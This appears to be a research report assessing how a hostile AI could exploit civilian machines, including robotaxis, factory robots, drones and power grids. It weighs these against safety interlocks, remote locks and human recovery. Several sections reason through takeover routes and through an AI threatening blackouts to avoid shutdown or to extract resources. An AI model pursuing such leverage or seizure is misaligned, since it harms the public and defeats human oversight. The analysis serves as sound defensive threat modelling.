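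Connectivity can also help owners defend civilian machines, because they can use it to disable stolen ones. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and moved it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. In *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, Fylyppov and Lister cite a Ukrainian businessman who said the thieves could not use the machinery because someone had locked it remotely. The trade magazine *Farm Equipment* reported that the dealership had disabled it, and that the troops stole 27 machines worth almost $5 million.

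The physical defences in Melitopol had failed completely, and the dealership couldn't get its machines back, but it could keep others from using them. An AI that physically seized a factory's robots might likewise be unable to use them if their maker could still lock them.

The link protects the owner only as long as the owner controls it. An AI that had taken over a robotaxi company's central system might block the command to stop the cars, or issue it before the company did. Owners are safer if they have a separate way to cut the connection. Ruter found that its Yutong buses had only one connection to their critical functions, so Ruter could easily isolate them. It is also adding a way to delay incoming signals, so staff can see an update before it reaches the bus.

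Ruter can isolate its buses with little disruption because a bus with a driver can run without a connection, whereas a disconnected robotaxi would not receive its next trip. The experts Ruter consulted warned that the risk will grow as buses get more driver assistance and autonomy, and Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure.

Getting machines back into normal service takes much longer than stopping them. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan had not resumed more than seven months after its cars stopped there. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), which Siemens Energy contributed to POWER Magazine, claims that utilities take months to recover from an attack. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells equipment and services to utilities. A recovery that long need not leave customers without electricity for months, since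 operators can restore supply before they have repaired every computer. Ukrainian operators did so by hand within hours of a 2015 attack.

Stopping machines across a whole country is also much harder than stopping one fleet, as the players in RAND's exercise recognised. But a country might not need to stop them all, because, as Chin and colleagues point out, losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A city that lost control of its robotaxis could still close roads and send police.

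Slow recovery may therefore not make civilian machines easier to exploit than missiles for an AI that needs them working, but it leaves them much more exposed to an AI that aims only to cause disruption.

### Thousands of owners

An AI that could take over most individual sites would still face civilian machines split among many owners. Factories use different robot makes, controllers and layouts, so access to one plant may be useless at the next. People also work at or near most of these machines.

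This diversity is a greater obstacle to an AI that wants to make things than to one that wants to cause damage. Suppose an AI needed ten different plants to make a robot and had an independent 90% chance of taking over each one. It would get all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but it would almost certainly get at least one. An AI that wanted to cause damage could use whichever plants it got.

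AI may weaken this protection by making unfamiliar systems much cheaper to study. A human team has to choose which networks are worth weeks of its time, but the faster model's median run in the AI Security Institute's test cost $168. Real factories would be harder than the test in some ways and easier in others, but a company can no longer assume that its equipment is too obscure to be worth attacking.

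Different owners may also depend on the same supplier. Ruter's experts found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that serves Yutong and other customers, and its provider has since fixed them. Fleets with a single owner, such as Amazon's, concentrate control further.

Having many owners is a better defence against a secret takeover. If each of 1,000 sites had a 1% chance of noticing an intruder, the chance that none noticed would be about 1 in 23,000. One discovery could alert the others, much as the stoppage in Wuhan put the whole Chinese industry on guard. This calculation assumes that the sites detect intruders independently. If they all relied on similar AI systems for monitoring, as in the world Christiano describes, the same fault could prevent all of them from noticing.

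## What safety interlocks and emergency stops prevent

If an AI got past a factory's network defences, the robots would still have devices meant to stop them. Engineers designed these devices to keep robots from crushing workers, not to counter hostile AI, but they let anyone nearby halt a robot, and they also limit how long it can run without people.

### How engineers make a robot cell safe

An industrial arm moves quickly through a space much larger than its base, so the usual protection is to keep people out while it runs. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for inspectors at the American workplace safety agency, describes a typical arrangement in which a fence surrounds the arm and a switch on the gate acts as a safety interlock, stopping the arm when the gate opens and keeping it from starting until the gate closes. Where parts have to pass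 in and out, there may be a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the arm when something breaks them. Pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners do a similar job.

Sometimes a person has to stand near a powered robot arm, usually to teach it a new motion. The arm then moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, under a fifth of walking pace, and only while that person holds a switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person might do either.

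Other arms work alongside people without a fence. Some slow down as a person approaches and stop before touching anyone. Others limit their force so that a bump causes no injury, which usually means running them well below their maximum speed and load.

The emergency stop backs up all this. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* explains that a single person can trigger it by hand. Volvo Trucks' *Safety Devices*, a training guide for factory workers, lists emergency stop buttons on the main panel, the handheld controllers, the fence and the gate. Any one of them shuts down the entire cell, and a worker can lock it in the pressed position. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. Under the regulation, releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

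Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories of stop defined by IEC 60204-1, an international electrical standard. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on. Emergency stops use category 0 or 1, so the motors always lose power. The current edition of the standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), also covers "safe torque off", in which a safety circuit prevents the motor's electronics from supplying the current that turns it.

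In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the whole cell. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few, and that the change left every manufacturer with gaps to fill. According to IBF Solutions, the revision also covers the normal stop, which should halt a robot without making it drop its load, partly so that workers no longer use the emergency stop for routine pauses.

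### Protection outside the main programme

If an AI rewrote the main programme that controls a robot arm's movements, only some protections would still work, depending on how engineers had built them.

A hardwired circuit consists of switches and relays connected so that opening any switch cuts the power, and it runs no programme. A programmable safety controller is a separate computer that reads the gate switches and light curtains, runs its own safety programme and checks itself for faults. A purely software limit is an instruction in the main programme, such as a rule that the arm must not cross a certain line.

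Only the limit set purely in software depends on the main programme. An AI that rewrote the programme could remove that limit, but a relay would still cut the power when someone opened the gate, and a steel block would still stop the arm from turning too far.

Many cells combine these methods. IFA's *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (2017), a German guide to safety controls, includes examples that mix electrical switches, hydraulics and programmable electronics. Programmable controllers are more flexible than relays, but somebody can change their settings. OSHA therefore suggests monitoring a checksum, a number calculated from the safety settings, to show quickly whether they have changed since the last inspection. Intruders have attacked safety controllers at industrial sites, so keeping the controller separate reduces the danger but does not eliminate it.

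### Different work behind the same fence

These devices respond to people's positions and the robot's movements, not to what the robot is making. Suppose the arm that welds car doors already had the gripper, clamps, parts and programme it needed to assemble gearboxes. It could switch to gearboxes without tripping any of these devices, as long as the gate stayed shut and the arm kept within its speed and space limits.

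Somebody would first have to enter the cell to fit the new equipment, and the arm would stop while they were inside. That gives people a chance to ask what the equipment is for, but an order for new tooling would look normal to most of them. OSHA also says each robot cell should have its own risk assessment, even if an identical cell stands nearby, because the two may be working on different parts. But the employer is responsible for the assessment, and the arm will still run if nobody does it.

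The devices are much better at limiting violence. A fenced arm can't reach anyone outside the fence, and a force-limited arm can do little harm as long as its limits hold. Any worker can stop either one without permission and without understanding what has gone wrong, and an AI on the network can't release an emergency stop button that someone has locked down.

But an emergency stop works only if a worker is there and sees a reason to press it. Each button at Volvo shuts down one cell, so stopping millions of robots this way would take very many people acting at about the same time. In Christiano's scenario, where the machines seem to be doing their ordinary jobs until the AIs revolt, few workers would think to stop them beforehand.

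### A night shift with nobody there

A robot makes a protective stop automatically when a safety device or its own sensors detect a problem. After many of these stops, a person has to confirm that the cell is clear. DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), from Germany's accident insurers, calls this the manual reset. An accident described by OSHA shows why it is needed. A service worker cleaned a light sensor's dirty reflector while the robot was still in automatic mode. This caused the sensor to signal that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker.

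The reset button should be outside the fence, with a good view of the danger zone, according to Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*. Pressing it allows the controls to accept a separate start command, but doesn't move the robot. Where a person could be hidden from view, the procedure may have an extra step. ABB's *Product manual* for one workstation describes an optional button inside the service area. A worker presses it, then has ten seconds to reset the light barriers from outside.

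In a hypothetical cell, an arm loads metal blanks into a machine tool, which produces a part every two minutes. The last worker leaves at 10 p.m. and the next arrives at 6 a.m., so a night without interruptions would yield 240 parts. At 1:10 a.m., after 95 parts, a blank slips out of position and the arm bumps into it. The robot senses the unexpected force and stops.

The factory's software reports the fault, but nobody is there to fix it. At 6 a.m. a technician opens the gate, removes the blank, looks for damage, closes the gate, checks that the cell is empty, and presses reset and then start. The cell has lost almost five hours to a fault that took minutes to fix. An AI running the factory could have seen the problem on camera immediately, but it would still have needed someone to fix it.

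Better-designed cells stop less often, and Universal Robots' *Ignoring Robot Stops* treats daily protective stops as a sign of bad design. Suppose a good cell has one at random every ten days on average, and a person must clear each one. The cell then has about a 97% chance of getting through an eight-hour night without a stop (e^(−1/30) ≈ 0.97). If everyone left for a month, it would run for an average of nine and a half days of that month. A production line of ten such cells that all depend on each other would last about one day on average. These figures exclude other causes of stops, such as a worn tool or a missing delivery.

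OSHA allows a robot to resume automatically once people have left its cell, provided sensors can confirm that nobody is inside. The European Union also permits an automatic restart if it creates no hazard. After a collision, however, Universal Robots' *Preventive Measures* tells users to remove the obstacle first, and it states that resuming after any robot stop must always be a deliberate human action.

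If a factory's owners put an AI in charge, it could order cells that stop less often, and general-purpose robots might one day clear jams as technicians do. An AI that seized an existing factory would at first have neither those cells nor those robots.

### Machines without fences

Cutting the power makes a robot arm safe because its brakes hold it in place, but doing the same to a drone or a walking humanoid could make the drone fall or the humanoid topple onto someone. These machines often have to stay powered until they reach a safe position, with software flying, balancing or steering them. Their protection therefore depends more on software than a fenced arm's does, although some of that software may run on a separate safety computer.

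| Machine | Main protection for people nearby | If the motors lose power | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot arm | Fence, interlocks and separate safety circuit | Brakes hold the arm | Applies |
| Warehouse robot | Closed area, or sensors that detect people | Usually stops where it is | Applies |
| Humanoid in a workplace | Sensors, force limits and balance software | May fall over | Applies |
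| Robotaxi | Driving software and brakes | Still has to brake and steer | Excludes motor vehicles |
| Delivery drone | Flight software | May fall | Excludes air transport |

The robot standard is similarly limited in scope. Part 2 covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), doesn't apply to airborne robots, consumer products, machines that carry people, or service robots in places open to the public. Road and aviation rules cover robotaxis and drones instead, but most of the physical barriers used around a factory arm wouldn't make sense on a street.

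Warehouse robots fall in between. They move around, but on a floor their owner controls, and stopping is usually safe. MiR's *Types of stop* explains that the company's mobile robots enter a protective stop automatically to keep nearby staff safe, and nobody can send them on a new trip until they come out of it.

The European Union will also restrict remote control of autonomous mobile machines. If a machine has a remote supervisor, that person will only be able to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while the supervision system is off. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, whatever orders it receives. A warehouse robot that meets these requirements should avoid hitting workers even if an AI has taken over the supervisor's computer, but it could still carry the wrong shelves to the wrong place.

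### Rules against tampering

Safety engineers traditionally worried about faults and human error, but newer rules also cover deliberate interference. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements, though ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that they apply only where cybersecurity affects robot safety. They might therefore not cover an intruder who made a robot produce the wrong part without endangering anyone.

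The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is also mainly about danger to people. Control systems will have to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks warrant it. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and ensure that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard.

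Two of the European Union's requirements come closer to dealing with retasking. A machine will have to record changes to its software or configuration, whether or not they are legitimate. An AI that gave a robot new work might leave evidence even if it tripped no safety device, but somebody would have to look at the record. Machines that learn and act with some autonomy must also be designed not to go beyond their "defined task and movement space". This might stop a learning robot from drifting into other work by itself, but it would do much less against an AI with the authority to redefine the task.

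The rules will take years to reach most machines in use. Machines placed on the EU market before the January date have to meet the older 2006 directive instead (Baker McKenzie, 2025). If robots last 12 years, as the IFR assumes, some of those sold in 2026 will still be working in 2038. China installs most of the world's new factory robots, and European law covers only the models that are also sold in Europe, although a maker may prefer to build one version for every market.

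Some of the detailed rules are also unfinished. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* describes the European standard on protecting machines against corruption as still in development. A separate law on the security of digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies in full from December 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Until then, manufacturers must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

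How well safety controllers are protected will depend heavily on which attacks manufacturers consider reasonably foreseeable. In the AI Security Institute's test, AI models broke into a simulated company network without human help, although no security team was defending it. A manufacturer that plans only for the human intruders of a few years ago may therefore underestimate the attacks its safety controllers will face. A hardwired gate switch is less exposed to these attacks because it has no software for an intruder to change.

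## How much harm vehicles, drones and grid controls could do compared with weapons

A fenced robot arm can't reach the public, but cars and drones move among people, and a grid control system can affect a whole region. An AI without weapons might use these systems to hurt or threaten people. Such harm would be catastrophic under the definition in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) if, for instance, it killed several million people or severely disrupted the world's social and political order.

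### The energy of a moving car

A 2.5-tonne car moving at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) has a kinetic energy of about 1.1 megajoules (½*mv*² = ½ × 2,500 × 30² = 1,125,000 joules). This is roughly the energy released by a quarter of a kilogram of TNT, which releases about 4.2 megajoules per kilogram.

If all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars moved at that speed at once, they would carry the energy of about one tonne of TNT. A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead releases the energy of 100,000 tonnes. Matching it would take about 370 million cars, more than six years of world production at the rate Shulman used.

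But energy is a poor measure of harm to people, which depends on how fast the energy is released and how much of it reaches them. A 50-gram chocolate bar contains about as much energy as the speeding car. Most of an explosion's energy goes into air, ground and buildings, whereas a car can kill the person it hits with only a small part of its energy.

Records of deliberate attacks are a better guide to the harm vehicles could do. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 270 vehicle attacks on the public worldwide since 2013. They killed 480 people and injured 2,757, an average of 1.8 deaths and about ten injuries per attack.

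If 4,000 hijacked cars each killed 1.8 people, about 7,000 people would die. That would be one of the worst attacks in history, though ordinary road crashes kill as many people worldwide every two or three days. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15,000 times as much energy as the 4,000 cars would, but it killed about 14 times as many people, very roughly 100,000. Comparing energy therefore overstates the difference in deaths by a factor of about 1,000.

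The estimate of 7,000 deaths is very rough. It may be too high, because the attackers in these records planned or at least intended their attacks, and each had full control of a vehicle until something stopped it. A robotaxi company would start disabling its cars within minutes if it still could, and people would get off the streets. But hospitals that can cope with one attack might not cope with many on the same day, which would raise the number of deaths. Even ten times as many deaths would be far below Chin's several million. At 1.8 deaths per car, killing 2 million people would take more than a million cars, and Waymo hopes to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

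Ordinary cars with an internet connection far outnumber robotaxis. The United States had over 40 million such cars by 2019. But most can't drive themselves, and a remote link that can stop a vehicle, like the one in Ruter's Chinese bus, doesn't necessarily let anyone steer it. For most of the world's vehicles, being stopped remotely is therefore a more realistic danger than being driven remotely.

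### Drones that carry parcels and drones that carry explosives

The drones used in Ukraine are weapons because people fit them with explosives. A large fleet of drones without explosives is further from being an air force than news of the war may suggest. The table compares typical published figures for a delivery drone and two military weapons.

| Machine | Load | Range | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
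| Delivery drone | 1 to 4 kg | 10 to 20 km from its base | Food, medicine, small parcels |
| Long-range attack drone (Shahed type) | About 50 kg | Over 1,000 km | Explosive warhead |
| Cruise missile (Tomahawk type) | About 450 kg | About 1,600 km | Explosive warhead |

The attack drone carries at least ten times the delivery drone's load at least fifty times as far. The last column matters more than these numbers, because an AI that took over a delivery company's software would have thousands of small aircraft carrying meals. It could make them crash, and a falling drone can badly injure someone. To do much more harm, it would need explosives, which the delivery company doesn't have and governments control, just as the welding arm would need a gripper it doesn't have.

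Even purpose-built military drones have trouble destroying large targets. IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* reports that Ukrainian drones can damage a Russian refinery but can't destroy it, while one direct hit from a Russian ballistic missile can flatten a power plant. Ukraine has compensated by sending repeated waves of drones at the same sites, which by some estimates costs it a billion dollars a month.

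Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply shows roughly how much effort it takes to wreck a national grid with weapons. The Polish research institute OSW reports in *Racing against the next winter* (2026) that Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones, about 130 a day, at the facilities of Ukraine's grid operator between 1 January and 24 February 2026. According to UN Ukraine, millions of people had electricity for only a few hours a day throughout January, and many also lost heating and water. Yet the grid did not collapse permanently, and Ukraine kept fighting, even after an attack on a scale that no delivery fleet could match.

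### Destroying things and stopping them

Russia's missiles destroy equipment that people then have to rebuild. Most of what an AI could do with civilian machines would instead disrupt services by stopping undamaged equipment. The main difference is how long the harm lasts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research rate loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A disruption can be very severe for a day and still have low persistence.

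Attacks on Ukraine's power stations have put generating capacity out of action for months. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported in March that Russia had damaged over 9 gigawatts of capacity since October, and that crews had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts. More than half of the damaged capacity was therefore still out of action five months after the attacks intensified. The damaged total equals almost a quarter of the roughly 38 gigawatts of controllable capacity that Ukraine had available before 2022, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

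Russian hackers also sabotaged part of the Ukrainian grid in September 2022, while missiles were striking it. In *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, Maschmeyer (2024) explains that nobody could separate the effect of the hacking from that of the missiles. A Ukrainian official who took part in the investigation told him it was unclear which had caused the outage. If the hacking contributed, its effect was too small to measure. This is a single case, but one of very few in which both kinds of attack hit the same system at about the same time.

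### When many cars stop at once

Disruption could still do serious harm if it affected enough machines. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models what would happen if many connected cars suddenly stopped where they were, but does not address how anyone would make them stop.

In an ordinary traffic jam, cars slow down gradually behind an obstacle. In the model, the stopped cars sometimes happened to line up across every lane, which closed the road immediately, however light the other traffic was. Physicists call the formation of such an unbroken barrier percolation. Percolation can then happen across a city, as closed roads cut districts off from each other.

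When the model was applied to a map of Manhattan, a few stopped cars left the road network connected, although they could badly affect individual neighbourhoods. Above a certain density of stopped cars, reached well before every car had stopped, the network split into separate pieces and most street corners lost their route to a hospital or fire station.

In the model, even 2,500 stopped cars left Manhattan as a whole connected. Waymo has only about 4,000 cars across all its cities, so its present fleet could hardly bring a city like New York to a halt. The model's results are more worrying for ordinary connected cars. But the model covers only the first moments after the cars stop and doesn't estimate how long drivers, police and tow trucks would need to clear a lane, which would determine how many people came to harm.

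Vivek and colleagues could not check their results against a real case, because nobody had disabled cars on this scale. The closest events since have been accidental, such as the stoppage of Apollo Go's taxis in Wuhan, which did not cut parts of the city off from each other. Neither the stoppage nor the model is much help in estimating an AI's chances of stopping far more cars on purpose.

The researchers also suggest dividing a city's connected cars among separate networks. If 20 networks each handled 5% of the cars, a break-in at any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city, so an intruder would have to get into several at once. Factories are protected in the same way because many different companies own them.

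### What past power cuts did

An AI could cause much more disruption by taking over a power system than a traffic system, because nearly everything else needs electricity. Intruders have cut power to the public before, and a recent accident shows how large a blackout can become.

Maschmeyer's earlier article, *The Subversive Trilemma*, analyses the two best-known cases, both in Ukraine. *Industroyer*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, gives the extent of the second. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes a failed attempt. The trade publication Digital Substation summarises the official figures for the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was not caused by an attack.

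| Event | Cause | Extent | Time to restore supply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Intruders | 230,000 people | 6 hours | Maschmeyer |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Intruders | A fifth of the city's consumption | 75 minutes | Maschmeyer, CCDCOE |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Technical failure | All mainland consumption | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Digital Substation |
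| Poland, December 2025 | Intruders | Over 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant | Customers lost nothing | CERT Polska |

The 2015 outage in Ukraine was the first confirmed case of hackers taking down energy infrastructure, according to CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. It was also small, affecting less than 1% of the population by Maschmeyer's figure and about 0.015% of the country's electricity consumption that day. The US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, reports about 225,000 affected customers. One customer is often a whole household, so the number of people affected may have been higher than Maschmeyer's figure. The power companies ended the outage by switching to manual control.

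The hackers spent 19 months preparing the first outage and 31 months preparing the second. Maschmeyer argues that intruders must trade off speed, intensity of effect, and control over what happens. They must learn how an unfamiliar system works while staying hidden inside it, and the more damage they want to do, the longer this takes and the more can go wrong. He judges that each outage gave Russia at most a negligible strategic benefit.

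A capable AI would probably need much less than the 19 months to learn a system. By 2022, hackers had already cut their preparation to two months, using what they had learned from the earlier attacks. Lack of control is harder to overcome, because an intruder can't rehearse a blackout on a real grid without somebody noticing. The AI's speed also wouldn't stop engineers from driving to a substation and closing the switches by hand.

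The Polish attack came during snowstorms and bitter cold. CERT Polska compares it to arson, since its only purpose was destruction. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. Security software blocked the attack on the large plant, which heats the homes of almost half a million customers. At a smaller plant serving 50,000 residents, the intruders shut down a turbine. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credits the operators' quick response with keeping the heat on.

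In August 2026 British newspapers reported a longer stoppage, at a power plant that Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026) describes as a small generator. Other generators on a grid can usually replace the output of a small one, so the four-day outage would have affected the plant's owner rather than the public.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about 90 seconds. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, according to *Blackout in Spain*. According to the final report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, the blackout resulted from a combination of factors, among them poor voltage control and power stations that disconnected one after another.

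This shows that a modern grid can collapse almost at once without anyone damaging it, but not that an intruder could deliberately cause the same combination of faults. The experts needed almost a year to explain how the faults had interacted.

The recovery is also evidence in the defenders' favour. Operators had restored 55% of Spain's supply by 22:55 the same day, just over ten hours after the failure. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* says that experts considered the recovery masterly given the size of the outage. But these operators had working equipment and nobody was opposing them. An AI that still had access to the control systems might slow a recovery considerably.

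The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout killed more people than the eight whose deaths officials attributed to it. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used earlier death records to estimate how many people would have died anyway. In Spain they found about 167 extra deaths on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Most were among women over 84. They found no clear increase in Portugal. They also found no clear increase in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days.

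A blackout of less than a day in mild weather caused about four deaths per million people in Spain. Longer outages can kill far more. Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without power for months in 2017, and an official estimate put the excess deaths at nearly 3,000 in a population of over 3 million. The storm and the damage to roads and hospitals caused some of those deaths. Still, if a blackout that long killed at the same rate across the United States, around 300,000 people would die.

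A very long blackout comes closer to the harm of nuclear weapons than anything else civilian systems could cause. But an AI would have to keep the power off for months while millions of people tried to restore it, and the intruders in the Ukrainian grid attacks kept it off for six hours at most.

### The grid as a threat

An AI might gain more by threatening to cut the power than by cutting it. A government that believed the threat might agree not to shut the AI down, or might give it money or computers. Controlling a fleet of cars would not give an AI as much leverage.

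An AI's threat to disrupt a power grid works only if the government believes the AI can carry it out, and can do so again. A short demonstration would be the obvious proof, but it would also alert the operators, who could then search for the intruder, cut remote connections and send staff to run the equipment by hand. Ukrainian companies could switch to manual operation in 2015 partly because they had Soviet-era equipment that people could still run by hand. This might be harder on a grid with fewer staff and more automation.

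Russia's campaign also suggests that power cuts are a weak means of coercion. Millions of Ukrainians spent a winter with a few hours of electricity a day, and their government did not give in. But people may endure more for their country's survival than they would to avoid making a modest concession to an AI. Ransom demands often succeed because paying is cheaper than resisting, so an AI that asked for little might do better than one that demanded obedience.

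An AI that cut the power would also endanger itself, because it runs in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. These usually have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or more, after which somebody has to deliver more diesel. Some new sites have their own gas turbines, which need the pipeline to keep supplying gas. Data centres also need cooling, network connections and staff, which are harder to maintain in a blackout.

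The AI could try to cut power only where it had no computers, or run copies in several countries and black out just one country. Either approach would require the precise control that Maschmeyer thinks intruders usually lack, because blackouts can spread. The Iberian blackout began with faults in Spain and spread to all of mainland Portugal and a small part of France, and ENTSO-E warns that local events can affect a whole connected system.

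An AI facing imminent shutdown might accept these risks, but one that planned to stay in control for years could not cut electricity for long without harming the industry it relied on. People would have similar leverage, because whoever controls a region's switches can cut power to its data centres.

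## How quickly factories can be changed to make something else

An AI that planned to stay in power would need factories to make robots, machine tools and spare parts, but most of the factories it could commandeer make other things. The AI would gain more from a car plant if the plant could quickly switch to making something more useful.

### What changing the product involves

Before a car plant can make humanoid robots, engineers have to design the robot in enough detail to specify every part and the order of assembly. Toolmakers then make the moulds, grippers and dies, which are shaped blocks that press sheet metal into form. Fitters build fixtures, the clamps and frames that hold each part in position, and engineers write new programs for the plant's robot arms. Meanwhile, buyers look for suppliers of thousands of new parts, and many of those suppliers have to retool their own plants.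 Staff then do slow trial runs and fix whatever goes wrong, and inspectors approve the robot once its parts fit and it proves durable.

| Step | What software alone could do | What needs hands |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nearly all of it | Building and testing prototypes |
| Tooling and grippers | Design them, write instructions for the machine tools | Loading the machine tools, finishing and fitting the results |
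| Fixtures | Design them | Building them, bolting them down, aligning them |
| Robot programmes | Write them, test them in simulation | Correcting them on real parts |
| Suppliers | Find them, negotiate, place orders | Retooling their plants, delivering the parts |
| Trial runs | Diagnose faults from measurements | Building the product, adjusting the machines |
| Quality approval | Analyse the results | Measuring parts, running products until they wear out |

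Software could do most of the designing and programming, but it couldn't finish any of these steps by itself.

Some plants are easier to switch to a new product than others. A flexible manufacturing system can make several related products on the same equipment because engineers designed it for that range. A reconfigurable system consists of modules that staff can add, remove or rearrange, so it can handle products that nobody planned for. Many car plants are flexible to some degree, but few plants of any kind are fully reconfigurable.

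Even flexible plants can take months to change over. Louisville Public Media's *Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant Rolls Out Navigators, Expeditions* (2009) reports that Ford spent four months and $200 million adding two large sport utility vehicles to a plant that made heavy pickup trucks. The plant had reprogrammable tooling, and the new vehicles were fairly similar to the old ones, much more so than humanoid robots would be.

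*AI-Powered Robotics in Industrial Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPT, explains that companies mostly use automation for large volumes of standardised goods, and that it quickly reaches its limits when products vary. Better software is starting to help. In a project described in the International Federation of Robotics' *Pioneering robotic Approach for Complex Assembly Process*, engineers used ready-made blocks of software to refine robot applications quickly, though this speeds up only the programming.

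### Bombers and ventilators

People who expect a rapid robot build-up often cite the American car companies that switched to making weapons in the Second World War. The best-known example is Willow Run in Michigan, a plant Ford built to make B-24 bombers. Because the plant was new, it shows how quickly a car company could learn to make something else, not how quickly an existing car factory could switch.

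Ford broke ground on a bomber plant in April 1941. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the tooling. The bomber had 1,225,000 parts and required more than 30,000 dies, as many as Ford would need for eight or nine car model changes.

According to the Henry Ford museum's history, *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford had divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, and its production methods depended on a fixed design. The government kept changing the design, and each change required slow and expensive alterations to the line. The problems lasted into 1943, and critics called the plant "Will it Run". Workers also kept leaving, which Michigan Tech attributes to the plant's rural location and better opportunities in nearby Detroit.

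Willow Run eventually reached the rate Ford had promised, about one bomber an hour. In April 1944 it made 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford. But this was three years after construction began, and the plant had government funding and a workforce that reached about 42,000.

Epoch AI compares how fast production grew before and after several sudden rises in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled every year. The last column shows the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

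| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
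| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

The drone figures look too low for an industry that grew from small workshops to over 2 million machines a year, so they may cover a wider class of drones. Synthetic rubber grew fastest partly because America made hardly any before the war, and building the industry still took four years.

Epoch AI considers increases of 1.4 to 2.2 times to be the best guide for robot production. It estimates that with a similar surge in demand, production of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones could double every 10 to 16 months. Production of robot arms now doubles about every eight years.

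The fastest well-known conversions came in 2020, when hospitals were short of ventilators. General Motors began working with the ventilator maker Ventec in March, delivered the first machines from an electronics plant in Indiana about a month later, and completed an order for 30,000 around the end of August. Ford and GE Healthcare took about as long to make 50,000 of a simpler model, which they had aimed to finish by early July.

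These companies skipped or shortened several of the steps. They used specialist firms' existing designs, and regulators relaxed the usual approval process. Workers assembled the ventilators largely by hand, so nobody had to convert an automated car line. An AI could also copy an existing robot design, but a humanoid is harder to make than a ventilator and has to withstand much more wear.

### Converting a car plant today

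Epoch AI estimates that a full retooling of an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, whereas a new factory in most Western countries takes at least two years. In China a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months and can take as little as 6 to 9. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars 8 months after groundbreaking. Taking over existing plants would therefore save an AI a lot of time in the United States but little in China, which has a much larger share of the world's industrial robots.

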